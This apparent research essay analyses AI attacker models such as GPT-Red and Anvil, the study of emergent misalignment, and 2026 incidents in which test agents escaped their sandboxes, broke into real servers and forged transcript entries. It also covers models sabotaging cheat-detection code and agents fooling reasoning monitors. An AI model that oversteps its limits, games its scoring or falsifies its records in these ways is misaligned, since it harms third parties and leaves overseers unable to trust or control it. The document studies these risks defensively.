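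Anthropic's work on the filters that protect Claude's hidden reasoning shows that skill at attacking AI outlasts the attacks it produces. As Anthropic improved these filters, 智东西 reports, the share of saved attacks that got past them fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. Anvil, which could write new attacks, still got through, but it needed more requests before half of its sessions produced a substantial leak. That number rose from 2,631 against an early version of Opus 5.5 to 9,003 against the current one, and from 1,254 to 3,764 against Fable 5.1, roughly tripling in both cases.

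Real users who tried to extract the reasoning did worse than Anvil. Over the same period, their success rate fell from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1 and from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5. Anthropic made other changes at the same time, so the filters don't account for the whole drop. Still, the filters on Fable 5.1 seem to have been good enough to stop the people attacking it, but not Anvil.

### New targets and new goals

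GPT-Red's most realistic test on an unfamiliar system was its attack on the office vending machine, where it achieved all three of its goals. The agent that runs the machine talks to customers over Slack, a workplace chat program. Wallace and colleagues cite Slack messages as an example of something GPT-Red never trained on.

Before GPT-Red attacked the real agent, Wallace and colleagues let it practise on a closely matched simulation, where it could see which tools the simulated agent used in response to its attacks. Few outsiders would have such a good copy, although a determined one could build a rough version from a public description and a similar model. The test therefore shows that GPT-Red could find a weakness in an unfamiliar product and that an attack developed on the copy still worked on the original.

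GPT-Red's three successes in three attempts also look more like one success, because once the agent took GPT-Red for a trusted administrator, all three requests (a price cut, a new order and a cancellation) were things an administrator might ask for. The test also involved only one machine, so nobody can use it to estimate how often GPT-Red would break other companies' agents. OpenAI told Andon Labs, which built the agent, about the weaknesses, and the two companies were testing new protections when OpenAI published the result.

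The data-theft tests on a coding agent were more systematic but closer to GPT-Red's training. The ten scenarios and the software it worked through were new, but stealing data was one of its training goals, coding agents were among its training targets, and the target model, GPT-5.4 mini, belongs to the family it had trained against. Its lead over GPT-5.5 on the harder tasks is good evidence that its skill carries over to new tools and tasks, but has little bearing on whether it would work against other companies' models. Wallace and colleagues name no target from another developer and do not say which model ran the vending machine.

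In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker Nvidia measured whether skill at attacking AI carries over to new goals. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model with ordinary safety training, to attack other models in pursuit of one set of goals. They then tested it on different goals, chosen because the usual safety datasets rarely cover them.

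| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Goals used in training | 33.89% of attacks succeed | 85% |
| Unseen goals, version that did best in development | 20.87% | 29.35% |
| Unseen goals, best version trained against Qwen3-8B | 20.87% | 37.8% |

The success rate rose by 51 percentage points on the familiar goals and by between 8 and 17 on the unseen ones, so some of the skill carried over, perhaps a sixth to a third. The comparison is rough, because a judge model scored the familiar goals while fixed detection programs scored the unseen ones. On some unseen goals, every version scored zero because the software that wrote the attacker's instructions had changed the goal into something the detector wasn't built to detect. Those zeros lower the average and may hide some transfer.

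The study also shows that more training does not always produce a more general attacker. Three passes through the training data gave the best results on familiar goals, but success on some unseen goals peaked earlier. Padmakumar and colleagues suspect that the model was overfitting after the first pass. Wallace's team found that attackers also became narrower when trained against an unchanging defender. A developer could therefore choose to train a narrow attacker, but would then have to train another one for the next model. OpenAI trained GPT-Red to be broad so that it could test unreleased models.

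Safety training did not stop Padmakumar's starting model from becoming an effective attacker, so a developer who is willing to train a model doesn't need to start with one that lacks refusals. The same is true of anyone else who can afford to train a model of that size.

### People and computer networks

Some attacks that work on models also work on people. Posing as an administrator, for example, is a common way to defraud office staff. Attack success also correlates with social-science scores, which suggests that good attackers understand persuasion. GPT-Red has probably learned something that applies to people too.

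The overlap may well be modest, though. Text that imitates a model's private reasoning has no obvious equivalent for a human victim. GPT-Red also learned by trying many drafts on a defender that kept no memory of them, often with a measure of how close each draft came to succeeding. A person remembers the last attempt, may become suspicious, and provides no such measure. Most manipulation of people also takes place over a long exchange, and GPT-Red had less training on attacks that build up over several turns.

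GPT-Red may be no better at deceiving people than GPT-5.5, the model it started from, but much more willing to try. GPT-5.5 could already write persuasive text, but its safety training should make it refuse many requests to deceive someone. GPT-Red was rewarded for deceiving other models during a very large training run. This is a guess, because Wallace and colleagues report no test of GPT-Red on people. A useful test would give both models the same persuasion tasks with consenting volunteers and count refusals separately from failures.

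Anthropic has found that general models with no special training in cybersecurity can already carry out attacks across networks of many computers when they have a suitable toolkit. GPT-Red presumably kept most of GPT-5.5's ability to write code, and it also learned to write programs that test many variants of an attack at once, which would help a hacker. But its reward depended on getting a model to misbehave, never on finding a flaw in ordinary software, so its attack training may have added little to the hacking skill it started with, or even reduced it. Wallace and colleagues publish no hacking score for GPT-Red, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how the training affected that skill.

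Anvil's hacking skill is easier to estimate because Anvil relies on Claude's own abilities, so it should be roughly as skilled as the underlying Claude model with the safeguards off. It may not need that much skill, since in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests the guarded target did the hacking and Anvil only had to get it to do so. An attacker model that is poor at breaking into networks could still be dangerous to them if it can recruit a model that is good at it. All the results that 智东西 reports for Anvil come from attacks on Claude models and their filters, not on people, other companies' models, or networks that Anvil attacked directly.

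### Emergent misalignment

The most troubling possibility is that attack training changes how a model behaves when it isn't attacking anything. Researchers have found that training a model on one narrow bad task can change its behavior outside that task, an effect they call emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. They then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) mentions answers that suggested self-harm or expressed racist and sexist views.

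A model in this state is different from one that has only lost its refusals. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes training that makes a model more likely to grant harmful requests from training that makes it behave badly across a wide range of prompts far removed from the training data. Companies that build attackers have to accept the loss of refusals, but they would not want a model that gives harmful advice unprompted or misleads its operators.

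Later work reproduced the effect with other models and other kinds of bad data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes training Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on risky financial material. The share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and the model's score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

Results vary widely around those averages. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage was broad but uneven across questions, and that the model's internal activity before the bad training partly predicted where it would appear. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which draws on more than a million answers, reports that the effect emerges late, after the model has learned the narrow task, so stopping training early can teach the task without the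 side effect.

Measurements of misalignment have the same weakness as jailbreak scores. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites research showing that the misalignment rate for the same answers changes substantially with the judge or the threshold used. That research also found that the usual test does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability, such as when a model talks nonsense after bad training. The cause of the misalignment is also in dispute.

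The experiments most relevant to attacker models involve reward hacking. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models to game the scoring of harmless tasks and found that this, too, spread to misaligned behaviour elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks of the kind used to train Claude. As it learned to cheat, it got worse on every measure of misalignment they tried. When they asked it to work on code meant to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, though nobody had trained it to do so.

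### Does permission make a difference?

Betley and colleagues ran a second version of their experiment in which the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but at the request of a user who said it was for a computer security class. The broad misalignment did not appear. What the model learned depended on whether the assistant appeared to be betraying a trusting user, as in the first version, or helping a teacher.

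MacDiarmid and colleagues found the same with reward hacking. When training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated almost always, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) tested this technique, called inoculation prompting, on other unwanted traits. They found that asking for a trait during training can make a model show less of it later, when it is no longer asked to.

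An attacker built by a company for its own testing is much closer to the security class case than to the trusting user case. The training prompts that Wallace and colleagues publish give the attacker the explicit goal of getting the defender to break its rules. GPT-Red's operator asks for the attack, and the only party deceived is another model in a simulation. If the permission results hold for this kind of training, most of GPT-Red's practice should not turn it into a generally malicious model. This is probably the best reason to think that attack training is less corrupting than it sounds.

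Permission covers only what the operator asked for, however, and attackers also earn rewards for things nobody wanted, such as exploiting an ambiguous rule in the grading code. Those successes are more like the cheating in MacDiarmid's experiment than like the security class. OpenAI could tell the attacker that cheating is fine, which might protect its character, but the attacker would then cheat freely and find fewer real weaknesses. OpenAI instead forbids cheating and tries to catch it, but any cheating it misses teaches the attacker that breaking the rules is rewarded.

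These experiments changed what models read during training. Telling an attacker model after training that its work is authorised may stop it from refusing, but nothing in this research suggests that this would undo a disposition the model has already acquired.

GPT-Red's training also differs from most of these experiments in scale. Betley used 6,000 examples, while GPT-Red's run used as much computing as the reinforcement learning for a commercial model. If misalignment comes from overtraining on a narrow task, a run that long is a reason for concern. But OpenAI mixed in ordinary tasks, including some meant to keep the model honest, and kept changing the defenders, so GPT-Red's training was far less narrow than training on insecure code alone. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) finds that training models against their own beliefs can induce misalignment, which is another reason for concern because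 an attacker writes things it should know are false. It is an open question whether writing a falsehood on request goes against a model's beliefs in the relevant sense.

### Repairing the damage, and checking for it

If attack training did cause wider damage, a developer might be able to repair it with a little more training. OpenAI reports in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on a small number of correct answers was enough to suppress emergent misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, even when the answers came from a different subject. OpenAI adds that this holds for emergent misalignment specifically, not for every kind of bad behaviour.

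The repair may be less complete than it looks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In the standard test, it gave almost no misaligned answers. With a system prompt resembling the original coding data, it gave them about ten times as often. The rate was still only 0.41%, but anyone relying on the standard test would have missed it. The contrast was starker in MacDiarmid and colleagues' cheating model, which behaved well in conversation after ordinary safety training but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

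An attacker model works almost entirely in conditions that resemble its training, so a friendly chat with GPT-Red would reveal little about its disposition. A better check would give it red-teaming jobs and examine its behavior outside the attack itself, such as whether it reports its results truthfully, respects limits that nobody enforces, and avoids tampering with the grading code. Wallace and colleagues report no such check and no results on the standard misalignment questions.

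The same check would need to include GPT-5.5, because models can behave badly without attack training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes recent incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems partly to a willingness to take harmful actions to pursue a narrow task. If GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 overstepped equally often, attack training would not be the cause.

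This worry mostly doesn't apply to Anvil, because the Claude model inside it has had no attack training. But that model still has to run with its safeguards off, and removing a model's refusals can have side effects. OpenAI found that its helpful-only version of GPT-4o, used for internal evaluations, recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject. Further training on harmless text written by people made this worse.

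OpenAI keeps GPT-Red apart from the models it sells, so its customers are unlikely to encounter any disposition GPT-Red has picked up. OpenAI's own staff are exposed to it, since they give GPT-Red a terminal, let it write and run code, and rely on it to stay within the test.

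## Escapes and leaks

A developer can lose control of an attacker model if the model acts outside its test or someone steals it. In 2026, several AI agents attacked real systems during tests, though none was an attacker model. No developer has reported the theft of an attacker model, but that year's security failures show how a thief might get one.

### What there is to lose

The developer of an attacker model has its weights, which are the trained parameters that hold its skill, and records of what the model found. Some people and software also have permission to run the model.

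| What could get out | Likely routes | Can the owner undo the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Hackers, an insider, or the agent copying itself | No |
| Access to a running copy | A stolen key, a contractor, or a malicious recruit | Yes, but not the answers already given |
| The collection of working attacks | An insider, a supplier's breach, or the agent posting them somewhere | Partly, by fixing the weaknesses |
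| The logs of its work | The same routes as the collection | Partly, by fixing the weaknesses |
| The method | Publication, or staff who change jobs | No |

Wallace and colleagues have already published the method of training GPT-Red in detail, along with some of the training prompts. So far, only OpenAI has the practice tasks and the computing power.

The logs may be more useful to a thief than the finished attacks, because they also contain the failed attempts and the feedback that led the attacker to revise them. Anvil's logs presumably include the scores that Anthropic's filters gave each request, which outsiders never see.

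Logs would also help someone copy the attacker without taking its weights. Anyone who can use a model can save its outputs and train another model on them, which is called distillation. A copy trained only on GPT-Red's finished attacks might learn to write similar ones, but it would learn little about how GPT-Red tests and revises its drafts. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally, so an outsider would first have to gain access. Some of the groups that might try are well resourced. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers suspected state-sponsored groups and commercial spyware vendors as well as ordinary criminals.

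### Agents that attacked real systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that agents had gone beyond a test and acted against real targets. All the tests measured how well a model can attack computer networks. The testers had turned off or reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. None of the agents had the job of defeating another model's safeguards.

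OpenAI's case was the largest. In July it ran many agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to obtain a hidden code. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main model was an unreleased research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They later gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

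*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra are staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

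The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task, so they had little need to steal answers. But they expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained the code as well, and they went to Hugging Face to find out how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. In its account, OpenAI gives more weight to agents looking for solutions online, but it agrees that many carried on long after they had the right code.

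The evidence about the agents' motives comes largely from their written reasoning, which may be incomplete. OpenAI also limited the investigation to the week of July 7 to 13 and could remove non-public information from the report. On the forum LessWrong, commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning* objected that the investigators could not run the main model and relied on GPT-5.6 to read the transcripts, although GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack.

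OpenAI missed earlier chances to stop the agents. One of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. In early July the security staff repaired the service the agents were misusing, but did not realise what they were using it for, and the tests resumed. An alert exposed the activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. OpenAI had software that monitors models' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI has since improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

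OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests had misunderstood each other and left the connection open, so the models did not have to break out.

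The three models behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered whether its target was real, decided it was still in a simulation, and published harmful code that 15 real systems then ran. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real.

Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In September, after a closer study, Anthropic (2026) revised that judgement and disclosed a fourth incident, from January. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and gave it clearer signs that it was on the real internet, which made little difference until the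 signs were unambiguous. When they restarted the research model, it usually kept attacking, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

AISI's testers had given the agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on August 4, describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are a poor guide to how often each model misbehaves, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

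In the most serious run, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and posed as several invented people to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

More cases probably exist. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

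### What carries over to attacker models

We can't estimate from these incidents how often an attacker model would escape. The agents had instructions to break into computers, so attacking a real server was close to what the testers had asked for. GPT-Red's task is to write text that misleads another model, and it can practise on simulated jobs without an internet connection. An attacker trained this way would have to depart much further from its instructions to do the same damage.

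But red teaming shares some of the conditions that seem to have caused the trouble, especially tasks that may have no solution. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An attacker model faces the same problem more often as its targets improve. GPT-Red's direct injections now almost never work against GPT-5.6, so an attacker that is rewarded only for success has a strong incentive to look for another way to get the reward. OpenAI's attackers have already exploited ambiguous rules in the grading code. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went much further, but they were also trying to get a better score without doing the task.

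Anthropic now advises testers to confirm that a task has a solution before giving it to an agent. Red-teamers often can't do this, because they run the attacker to find out whether a weakness exists. They could instead reward it for stopping and reporting that it found nothing. OpenAI is training its general models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. But much of an attacker model's value comes from persistence, and one that learns to stop early may miss weaknesses that a criminal would find.

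An attacker model may also be unusually good at getting past monitoring, because many monitors are themselves AI models. When Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on its July incidents, the ones that read a model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. Mythos 5 was a general model and may not have been trying to mislead anyone, whereas GPT-Red was trained in a very large run to mislead other models, and one of its best attacks imitates a model's reasoning. A developer should therefore rely mainly on controls that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as a network that blocks every outgoing connection.

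Agents can also mislead one another. In the OpenAI incident, one agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and continued. An attacker model that could send messages to ordinary agents would probably be better than most at producing permissions like this. In AISI's test, an agent built to attack networks planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them. This is prompt injection, the technique GPT-Red specialises in.

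Most attacker models also have fewer restraints than some of the models in these incidents. Anthropic's models ran without filters but kept their refusal training, which a serious attacker model usually has to do without. It is unclear how much this would matter, since refusal training did not stop Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5.

The records that developers use to check an agent's behaviour may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained false entries, which agents had created to make one command look like another. All the examples they saw were small trials aimed at fooling the scoring software, not people. Still, if an attacker can alter its own logs, its developer may not know what it did or which attacks it found, so the logging software should run where the attacker can't reach it.

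Neither company reported that a model had copied its own weights. Limits on outgoing traffic make a frontier model's weights difficult to copy because the files are very large, but a working attack may be only a few paragraphs long. During the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied private test data into a public dataset. An attacker model that published its own results this way would give working attacks to anyone who found them, even if its weights were never copied.

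### What the testers changed

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training and had previously monitored only its "highest risk workloads" closely. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company is moving code written by models into more isolated environments and has added controls so that one compromised service should not be enough to reach the internet. Staff who receive the most severe kind of alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

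OpenAI also requires monitoring of reasoning in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, an earlier model. Read literally, the rule covers GPT-Red when it attacks GPT-5.6 or a newer model, but perhaps not when it attacks older ones. OpenAI may well monitor GPT-Red anyway. But a threshold based on general ability doesn't suit a model whose danger comes from special training. A rule that explicitly included attacker models would cover attacks on older models too.

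Anthropic paused its own hacking tests briefly and those run by outside partners for longer. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a new classifier that looks for attempts to leave a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices:

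- The test environment should have no internet access by default, and the tester should check this before every evaluation.
- The model should first try to escape under close supervision, so that people can fix any weaknesses it finds.
- The prompt should state the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims that may turn out to be false.
- A monitor should watch the run as it happens and end it if the agent goes beyond those limits.

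Most of these practices would work for attacker models with little change. The supervised escape attempt needs more care, because it gives an attacker practice at escaping. A developer could have a different model look for the weaknesses instead.

Anthropic had strengthened its internal security before July. Starting in April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It acknowledges that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Security work could similarly overlook an attacker model lent to an outside tester.

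AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test. Such access had been standard in this kind of testing. It is also introducing monitoring during tests and extra checks that each task has a legitimate solution, and auditing past tests for similar behaviour.

### Contractors and suppliers

The evidence on people is at least as worrying as the evidence on agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a safeguard failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside workers rate and test Claude's answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging that would have sent dangerous conversations for review.

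Outside suppliers vetted these workers, and many of the suppliers could not have screened out someone who wanted to build weapons. Anthropic wrote that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of them, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Red-teaming jobs are especially useful to such a person because the work includes asking for forbidden information.

That also makes misuse hard to find afterwards. Anthropic had a Claude model check every message the workers had sent, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. That may be right, but a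 malicious red-teamer's conversations would have been among the 378, of which staff read only 30.

A few contractors also exploited a flaw on the same platforms to obtain an access key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without its biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and shut off access within 90 minutes. Nobody took any model weights, but the contractors could use the model without them.

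Data stolen from a supplier can also help an outsider gain access. *AISN 71*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, reports that hackers stole and auctioned private data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic. The data included material that could help someone impersonate the experts Mercor hires. A thief might use an expert's identity to get a red-teaming job without attacking an AI company's own systems.

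### What a thief would have to take

When an attack system is a general model with an attack prompt, a thief gains almost nothing by stealing the prompt, because anyone with a capable and compliant model can write a similar one. A company can't do much to stop people from writing and using such prompts, except keep its own models from complying.

Someone who copied Anvil's instructions and tools would also need permission to run Claude without its safeguards. Even with a stolen permission, the thief's work would run on Anthropic's computers, where Anthropic could detect it and cut it off. That protection depends on logging, which was missing for 11 months on the contractor platforms. If an agent is built on an open-weight model, a thief needs only the instructions and tools, because the model can be downloaded and run where the agent's owner can't cut it off.

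Most of the value of a trained attacker such as GPT-Red is in its weights. OpenAI can keep these in a few places and give only a few people access, which is easier than supervising thousands of accounts. But if someone copies them, OpenAI can't get them back or see what the thief does with them. The blogger thezvi (2026) complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's protection for its weights is still at ASL-3, a level on the company's own scale, although its models have become much more capable.

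The failures disclosed in 2026 mostly involved access and records, and none of the companies reported stolen weights. On this evidence, an agent like Anvil is more likely to leak than a trained attacker, but its owner has a better chance of limiting the damage. But the evidence is biased, because a foreign intelligence service that copied a model's weights would try to hide the theft, and the company might never find out.

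A developer can reduce the risk from a trained attacker by locking it away between uses. OpenAI (2026) did something similar after the Hugging Face incident, when it deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and closed it to its researchers. But nobody can study a locked model, as the outside investigators found when they asked to test this one. GPT-Red could be easier to manage, since OpenAI could unlock it for a round of training or testing and lock it again afterwards.

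## What a leaked attacker would add for people who misuse AI

A stolen attacker model adds harm only if it lets someone do something they couldn't otherwise do. GPT-Red would be of little use to a gang that already hijacks AI office assistants with free tools, but it might help a great deal if the gang had tried and failed. The case for building attacker models has as its third premise that the danger they add is smaller than the gain, which depends on how much they would add to what people who misuse AI can already do.

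### Harm compared with what?

The same question comes up in the debate over open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that researchers studying these models often failed to ask whether people could already do the same harm with a web search or a closed model. For example, an open model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet. They set out six steps for measuring the extra risk, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six of the seven studies they checked. The same steps can be used to measure the extra risk from a stolen attacker model.

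| Step | What it would involve for a stolen attacker model |
|---|---|
| Threat | Say who has the model and what they want, such as a fraud gang that hijacks office assistants |
| Existing risk | Find out how often the gang succeeds with the tools it already has |
| Existing defences | List the limits, filters and monitoring that its victims already use |
| Extra risk | Run the stolen model and the gang's usual tools against the same targets |
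| New defences | Estimate how quickly the victims could respond once they knew of the theft |
| Uncertainty | State what the estimate assumes, such as that the model works on other companies' products |

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two kinds of misuse. They judged that open models added little risk in the search for software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the same models with better access to their own systems. They judged the added risk from faked sexual images to be considerable, because the models let people without special skills target a particular person, and good defences were hard to find. AI agents have since become much better at hacking, so the judgment about software flaws is out of date, but the reasons behind it still apply. For its developer, a stolen attacker model would be like the software case, because the developer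 has the same model and can fix the weaknesses it finds. For a company with neither the model nor the fixes, it would be closer to the case of faked images.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations of open-weight models still do not compare them systematically with existing tools. The closest such comparison for GPT-Red is by Wallace and colleagues, who compared it with an ordinary GPT-5.5 and found that GPT-5.5 fell behind only on the harder data-theft tasks. This probably understates what a criminal would gain from a leaked GPT-Red, because without it the criminal would have to get GPT-5.5 to cooperate or use a weaker model.

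### Who gains when the knowledge gets out

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing research helps defenders more than attackers. They wrote after OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, in February 2019 for fear of misuse. Two master's students built and released their own version to show that holding it back was futile. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code because it believed defenders needed to study the threat. The later case for GPT-Red uses similar reasoning, but OpenAI has kept GPT-Red private.

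Shevlane and Dafoe thought that these researchers had borrowed too much from computer security. Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and could not have got it anyway. It helps defenders only if they didn't already know about the problem, a fix exists, and they can spread the fix easily. Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and automatic updates deliver it. Flaws in locks can be much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was for each building to give up master keys.

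Weaknesses in AI models fall in between. A company that runs its model on its own servers can protect every customer with one change, which is even easier than sending out updates. But retraining may only make an attack work less often. Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be hard to defend against because so much of it exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. Their concern applies less to attacks on AI models, because the target is software its owner can change.

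By the same reasoning, an unnoticed theft of an attacker model is worse than a published attack, because only the thief learns anything from the theft, whereas defenders learn of a published attack at the same time as everyone else. Someone who favours openness about attacks can therefore still worry about leaks.

According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. If GPT-Red's weights leaked, that would mean groups that could run the model but not pay to train it, while a leaked file of working attacks would put almost anyone in the zone. A government with a strong AI programme might gain least from either leak, because it could build its own attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against basing the argument on such governments, since there are many more wrongdoers with less talent and computing power.

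### Reasons to expect a small uplift

People outside the largest companies can already build attackers. A university team first posted *PISmith* (2026) in March, four months before OpenAI announced GPT-Red. The paper describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning on much the same idea as GPT-Red. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker from an open-weight model with four billion parameters. Within ten tries, it succeeded in 93.8% of test cases against GPT-5.6 Luna, 7.3% against GPT-5.6 Sol, and between 21.8% and 95.4% against models from other companies that it had never trained against.

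A model that small can run on a good home computer. Training it costs more, because every practice attack is a paid query to the target, and the team could not afford to train against Sol. Still, it did strikingly well on Luna compared with GPT-Red. GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded in 2.94% of attempts on Luna, so ten independent tries would produce at least one success only about 26% of the time. The two tests differ, and Luna had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the small attacker is not necessarily stronger in general. But someone who wanted to attack Luna might do better with a model that a university can build than with a stolen copy of GPT-Red.

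Agents can also do some of the research. In *Claudini* (2026), agents running on public models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.6, wrote attack methods that beat more than 30 earlier ones, and the two best agents reached the same idea independently. These methods mostly recombine published ideas. They need access to the target's weights, so they threaten open-weight models more directly than closed products.

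A prompted general model may be enough to defeat easier targets, and FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks cost under $300 each. A criminal with modest skills can start with these methods, so a leaked attacker would change little for anyone whose targets are that weak.

Other people may also find the same weaknesses. GPT-Red's best-known discovery was a type of attack that imitates a model's own reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the same type of attack, discovered independently, and reports a 60% success rate against frontier models. The paper appeared in March, so a later leak of GPT-Red's version would have revealed specific, polished attacks, but the idea behind them was already public.

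Ordinary software provides a similar case. MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in server firmware that both an Anthropic model and Google found. Fixes may take months. As tools improve, different groups will probably find the same weaknesses more often, so keeping one group's results secret will protect people less.

Two examples show that rediscovery happens, but not how often. They are a biased sample, because rediscoveries come to light when both finders report them. If GPT-Red has found a weakness that nobody else knows about, OpenAI has good reason not to disclose it. The argument depends heavily on what share of an attacker's discoveries other people would make, and the companies that could estimate that share have not published an estimate. A developer could start by checking how many of its attacker's old discoveries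 later turned up in bug reports or in real misuse.

### Reasons to expect a large uplift

Chris Choquette-Choo, one of the OpenAI researchers who created GPT-Red, said in July 2026 that it is "not a trivial thing that someone else could easily do". The team had worked on it for more than a year with the computing power of one of the world's richest companies. He was responding to the worry that publishing the idea would lead others to copy it, which OpenAI has an interest in calming. But if he is right, theft becomes more serious, because a thief would get a system they couldn't easily build from the published idea.

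The best evidence of what a thief would gain comes from OpenAI's older models, on which GPT-Red's attacks worked up to nearly twice as often. OpenAI has also said that some of its strongest attacks worked more than 90% of the time against GPT-5, released in August 2025, and less than 23% of the time against GPT-5.6. If a company has never trained its models against such an attacker, they may be as vulnerable as GPT-5. This is an inference, since Wallace and colleagues report no attacks on other developers' models, and those developers have their own defences.

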